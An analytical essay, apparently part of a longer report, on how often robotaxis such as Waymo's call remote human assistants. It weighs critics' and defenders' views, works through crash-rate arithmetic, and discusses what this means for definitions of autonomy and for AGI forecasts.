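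A low crash rate doesn't show how reliable the software is without help. The rate could be low because the software rarely needs assistants, or because assistants catch hundreds of its mistakes a day. Even a complete record of how the cars perform without help wouldn't give the crash rate with help, because assistants also make mistakes.

What happens without help also depends on what the car does when nobody answers. The usual result is a blocked lane if the car stays where it is, but it may drive through a red light if it acts on its best guess. A car that always stops safely could still be useless without remote help, because it would never finish some of its trips.

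### Whether a car that calls for help is autonomous

Three critics think that frequent help undercuts the companies' claims. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls the robotaxi services "somewhat less" than Level 4. He accepts that giving a car high-level commands remotely is different from grabbing the wheel, but he objects that the industry used to promise a car that would need no further human input once it had a destination. Passengers instead got a car that is believed to call for human help every few miles.

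Brooks also describes an encounter outside his house, on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. A FedEx driver was unloading a pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck when an empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed up. It tried twice more, waited, then turned around and drove back uphill, which he took to mean that a remote assistant had stepped in. He believes the car never detected the FedEx driver. If he is right, the car needed help well before it requested any, which undermines the claim of autonomy more than frequent requests would.

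Brooks's view is too strict as a reading of J3016, since Level 4 permits remote assistance, but it fairly describes the gap between what robotaxi companies promised and what they have delivered.

Marcus interpreted Cruise's figures more harshly in November 2023. He relayed a claim that Cruise relied on remote staff to make its AI look stronger than it was, though he admitted that he didn't know the source well. Missy Cummings told him that remote operators could well be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving". Marcus acknowledged that Cruise might simply be fussy and the interventions trivial. He wanted to know what the operators were doing and how the cars would manage without them.

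That request still stands, although remote assistants are no longer a secret. Marcus also claimed that no product needing help so often could make a profit. That claim has held up less well, because sharing assistants among 15–20 cars had already removed most of the cost of a driver.

Brad Templeton argues that requests for remote help harm neither safety nor the business. His argument is strongest when a car asks early, waits safely and gets its answer in seconds from someone who also serves many other cars. Brooks disagrees about the money and expects the rate of human intervention to determine which services become profitable. They are partly counting different people, since Brooks includes cleaners, staff who plug the cars in, and gig workers who earn about $20 through an app called Honk for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Templeton's argument works for remote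 assistants, but the costs of these other workers could still make a service unprofitable.

Templeton is right that a request for help is not a near miss. But he can't infer from the request rate that the cars would be safe without the remote assistants' answers, and Marcus can't infer from it that they would be unsafe.

### Judging the car and the assistant together

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman thinks people will always be involved, so arguing about whether they are misses the point. He thinks the question should be whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant together are acceptably safe.

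Koopman's main example is a San Francisco incident in which an assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman argues that whoever decides to enter a junction against a red light would usually count as the driver. Waymo told the Senate that an assistant's information is "just one additional input" to the car, but Koopman replies that the same is true of an accelerator pedal.

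He suggests that a Waymo car might be said to drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but a human driver has to watch the road throughout. This describes the red-light case reasonably well, since the car depended on a person for a fact that it did not check successfully, but it describes most requests poorly. The assistant isn't watching for hazards and has no brake, so calling them a Level 2 driver would give them a duty they can't carry out. The car has also often solved the problem before the answer arrives.

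The newsletter Changing Lanes prefers a comparison with air traffic control, because remote staff help with ambiguous situations but don't steer. The comparison also supports Koopman, because a controller can endanger an aircraft without flying it, for example by clearing it onto an occupied runway. An assessment of the safety of air travel therefore has to include controllers as well as pilots.

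Koopman and Waymo agree, for different reasons, that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of driving. Waymo's reason is that its cars resolve most requests themselves. Koopman worries about what companies will do to lower the count, because he sees more danger in cars that fail to request help. Two companies' cars have had trouble with freshly poured concrete, and a car that drives into it without requesting help has a lower request count than one that stops and requests it.

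### How safe an unaided car would have to be

Waymo's safety data page gives a human benchmark of 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A car that asks for help every five miles, which is close to the interval that Cruise gave in 2023, according to Gizmodo, would make 53,000 requests over that distance. Without help, it would match the human benchmark only if no more than one in 53,000 of those situations ended in an injury crash, even if it never crashed at any other time.

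A real car crashes at other times too. Let c be its crash rate per mile with help available, m the miles between requests, and d the extra chance of a crash, per request, when nobody helps. Then:

crash rate without help = c + d ÷ m

If h is the human rate, the unaided car does at least as well as a human when d ≤ m × (h − c). The table uses Waymo's figures for c and h, but the request intervals are assumptions because Waymo doesn't publish its own.

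| Kind of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's cars with help, per million miles | Highest tolerable d, one request every 5 miles | Highest tolerable d, one every 50 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

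Most wrong guesses in traffic don't hurt anyone, so one in 65,000 is less strict than it may sound. Suppose the car acts on its best guess whenever nobody answers, is wrong 1% of the time, and injures somebody in one out of 1,000 wrong guesses. The extra risk is then one in 100,000 per request, which is within the limit for injury crashes. If the car is wrong 10% of the time, the risk is one in 10,000, which adds 20 injury crashes per million miles and makes the car more than five times as dangerous as a human driver.

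So a car that requests help every five miles might, without that help, be safer than human drivers or be dangerous. Cruise's figures are consistent with both Marcus's suspicion and Templeton's confidence.

Waymo's point that cars resolve some requests themselves narrows the range. If its cars ask for help every five miles and resolve 90% of those requests before an assistant answers, they handle 180,000 requests without help per million miles. Over the same distance they have 0.67 injury crashes from all causes, so at most about one in 270,000 unaided requests could have ended in an injury crash. This upper limit would be higher if the cars asked less often, because the same number of crashes would be divided by fewer requests.

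This is decent evidence that most requests are not emergencies, but not much evidence about the other 10%, which the car couldn't resolve in time. On these assumptions, the car makes such a request every 50 miles, and the last column of the table applies. The car would need to handle 6,500 of these hardest requests alone for each additional injury crash.

### Evidence from requests that went unanswered

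The companies' assurances that their vehicles stay safe without an answer are statements about design, and none comes with a measured rate of crashes.

Breakdowns have provided a few natural experiments, but all were too small to be conclusive. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the San Francisco power failure. Even if every stop had been an unanswered request and none had led to an injury, that would show with 95% confidence only that the risk of injury was below about one in 530 per request. Testing the limit of one in 6,500 would take nearly 20,000 unanswered hard requests without an injury.

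The stall in Wuhan shows that a stopped car can be dangerous. A few per cent of the stationary robotaxis there were hit from behind, but that rate on a ring road doesn't apply to a car waiting for advice on a quiet street.

In other cases, help made matters worse. Without an answer from remote assistance, the car in Austin might have kept waiting for the school bus, and the car in Koopman's red-light incident might have stayed behind the line. For requests like these, d is negative, and a full accounting would subtract them from the crashes that assistants prevent.

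The companies could estimate d without stranding anyone. According to its letter, Waymo logs every interaction and trains its assistants on recordings of real events. Its engineers could replay past requests in simulation without the assistants' answers, let the software decide what to do, and count the collisions. The result would be only an estimate, because it is hard to make the other simulated drivers behave realistically. None of the seven letters to Markey reports such a test.

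Markey asked how often an assistant's answer changes the car's plan, a simpler figure that would help a great deal. If a car requested help every five miles and the answer changed its plan 2% of the time, help would change the plan only once every 250 miles. The unaided car would then match human drivers if, without help, fewer than one in 1,300 of those cases would have ended in an injury.

### What Waymo's crash record measures

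Waymo's cars have a very good safety record with remote assistance. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That is about three of these more serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers.

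This measures the combined system that Koopman wants to judge. The total includes any injury crash that an assistant caused and is lower for every one that an assistant prevented. A passenger deciding whether to get in needs this information, but it doesn't show whether the software could manage alone.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. It adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries in this way, which, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are. The benchmarks exclude freeways. According to Waymo, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted an earlier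 paper covering 56.7 million miles, in which the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, a figure that is now 93%.

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out some of the harm a robotaxi can cause while it waits for remote assistance. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, so the comparison excludes a crash in which a driver swerves around a waiting robotaxi and hits a cyclist. It also excludes delays to ambulances held up by a stopped robotaxi. A stopped car is more likely to cause harm in these ways than by hitting somebody.

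Some of the harm from stopping might appear in front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's advantage is smallest. Its cars were in 88 such crashes that caused an injury, 48% fewer than the benchmark of 169. These crashes make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's summary doesn't show how many involved its car being hit from behind, or how many happened while the car was waiting for an assistant.

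The trend may be more revealing than the total. Waymo reported in a February 2026 letter that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, so the safety advantage has not shrunk as the mileage has more than doubled. Waymo also says that its requests per mile have fallen materially. If both are true of the same period, the cars are using less help without becoming more dangerous. That would be evidence that the software is improving, and Waymo could strengthen it by publishing the two series together.

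### Whether help makes itself unnecessary

Each answer from a remote assistant also shows how to handle a situation that was difficult for the software. According to Motional's letter, paths reviewed by a person can become training data, which the company uses to reduce future requests for help and to share what one car has learned with the whole fleet.

Motional's figures suggest that this, or ordinary engineering, has worked for at least one kind of problem. The share of remote interactions involving static obstacles fell from about 90% to 6%, but the total number of interactions may not have fallen. If the other kinds had become ten times as frequent per mile, a distance that produced 100 interactions in 2022 would now produce 106.

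Obstacles have almost certainly become less of a problem. They would cause as many interactions per mile as in 2022 only if the total were 15 times higher. Motional credits better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres, which is plausible because a car that can change lanes needs less help getting past a parked van.

Progress in reducing requests for help tends to slow down. Suppose 1,000 kinds of situation cause requests, and the tenth most common occurs a tenth as often as the most common, the hundredth a hundredth as often, and so on. Solving the ten most common kinds removes 39% of requests. Engineers have to solve another 90 to reach 69%, and another 400 to reach 91%. The 500 rarest kinds cause the remaining 9%, and a car may drive a very long way before it meets any particular one of them. Each new city also adds new kinds.

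The share of assistants' answers that change the car's plan would help show whether cars ask for help less often because the software has improved or because the company has raised the threshold for asking. If the software has improved, assistants should disagree with it less often, and crashes shouldn't rise. If the company has only raised the threshold, cars first stop asking about plans that assistants would easily confirm, so assistants disagree with a larger share of the remaining requests.

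### Forecasts that turn on the definition

Whether robotaxis have arrived depends on whether the test is an empty driver's seat or no human help at all. Brooks has scored his own forecasts since January 2018, and his tables show how much the choice of test matters.

Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early. He did not mark his forecast wrong, because there were "humans in the loop", though it was badly wrong if the only test is an empty driver's seat. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what people had expected. He also notes that Waymo is less flexible than a human driver about where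 it stops. He had likewise refused to count Cruise's 2023 service in San Francisco as driverless once the company admitted how often people assisted its cars.

In mid-2026, Brooks loosened the test for his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services like Waymo's, but still excluded cars with a safety driver in either front seat. The forecast remained safe because Waymo, which was in five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026, would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Counting such services would, however, have made his forecast for 2032 wrong.

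Brooks's strict standard is also hard to apply evenly. He contrasts Waymo with the warehouse robots of his company, Robust AI, which work without remote staff. But anyone in the warehouse can take hold of one of these robots and redirect it, which is also human help.

In the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo, the commenter bhelkey accuses Brooks of "rules lawyering". Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024 and Zoox about 28,000, which bhelkey considers good enough to call the cars self-driving. The complaint that Brooks is changing the test has some force, but these figures don't support it because disengagement reports leave out requests for remote assistance.

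Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work that people do, run into the same difficulty. Suppose an AI system keeps a company's books and refers one invoice in 200 to a person. Some forecasters would say that AI can now do bookkeeping, and others that it can't yet. If one person can handle the referred invoices from 40 companies, most of the effect on bookkeepers' jobs has already happened either way.

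Anyone who uses robotaxis as a precedent for AGI timelines therefore has to choose a test first. If the test is an empty driver's seat, the technology was open to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, and AI looks somewhat late compared with the predictions of the 2010s. If the test also rules out human help, Waymo had not passed it by 2026, so the delay is still growing and AI looks stuck.

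A forecaster can avoid much of the argument by stating how much help is allowed, such as nobody in the car and at most one assistant on duty for every 50 cars on the road. Waymo would have failed that test in February 2026, when it had roughly 23 cars per assistant on duty by the earlier estimate. Because the test measures labour, a forecast about the software's competence would need a different limit, on how often an assistant's answer changes what the car was going to do.
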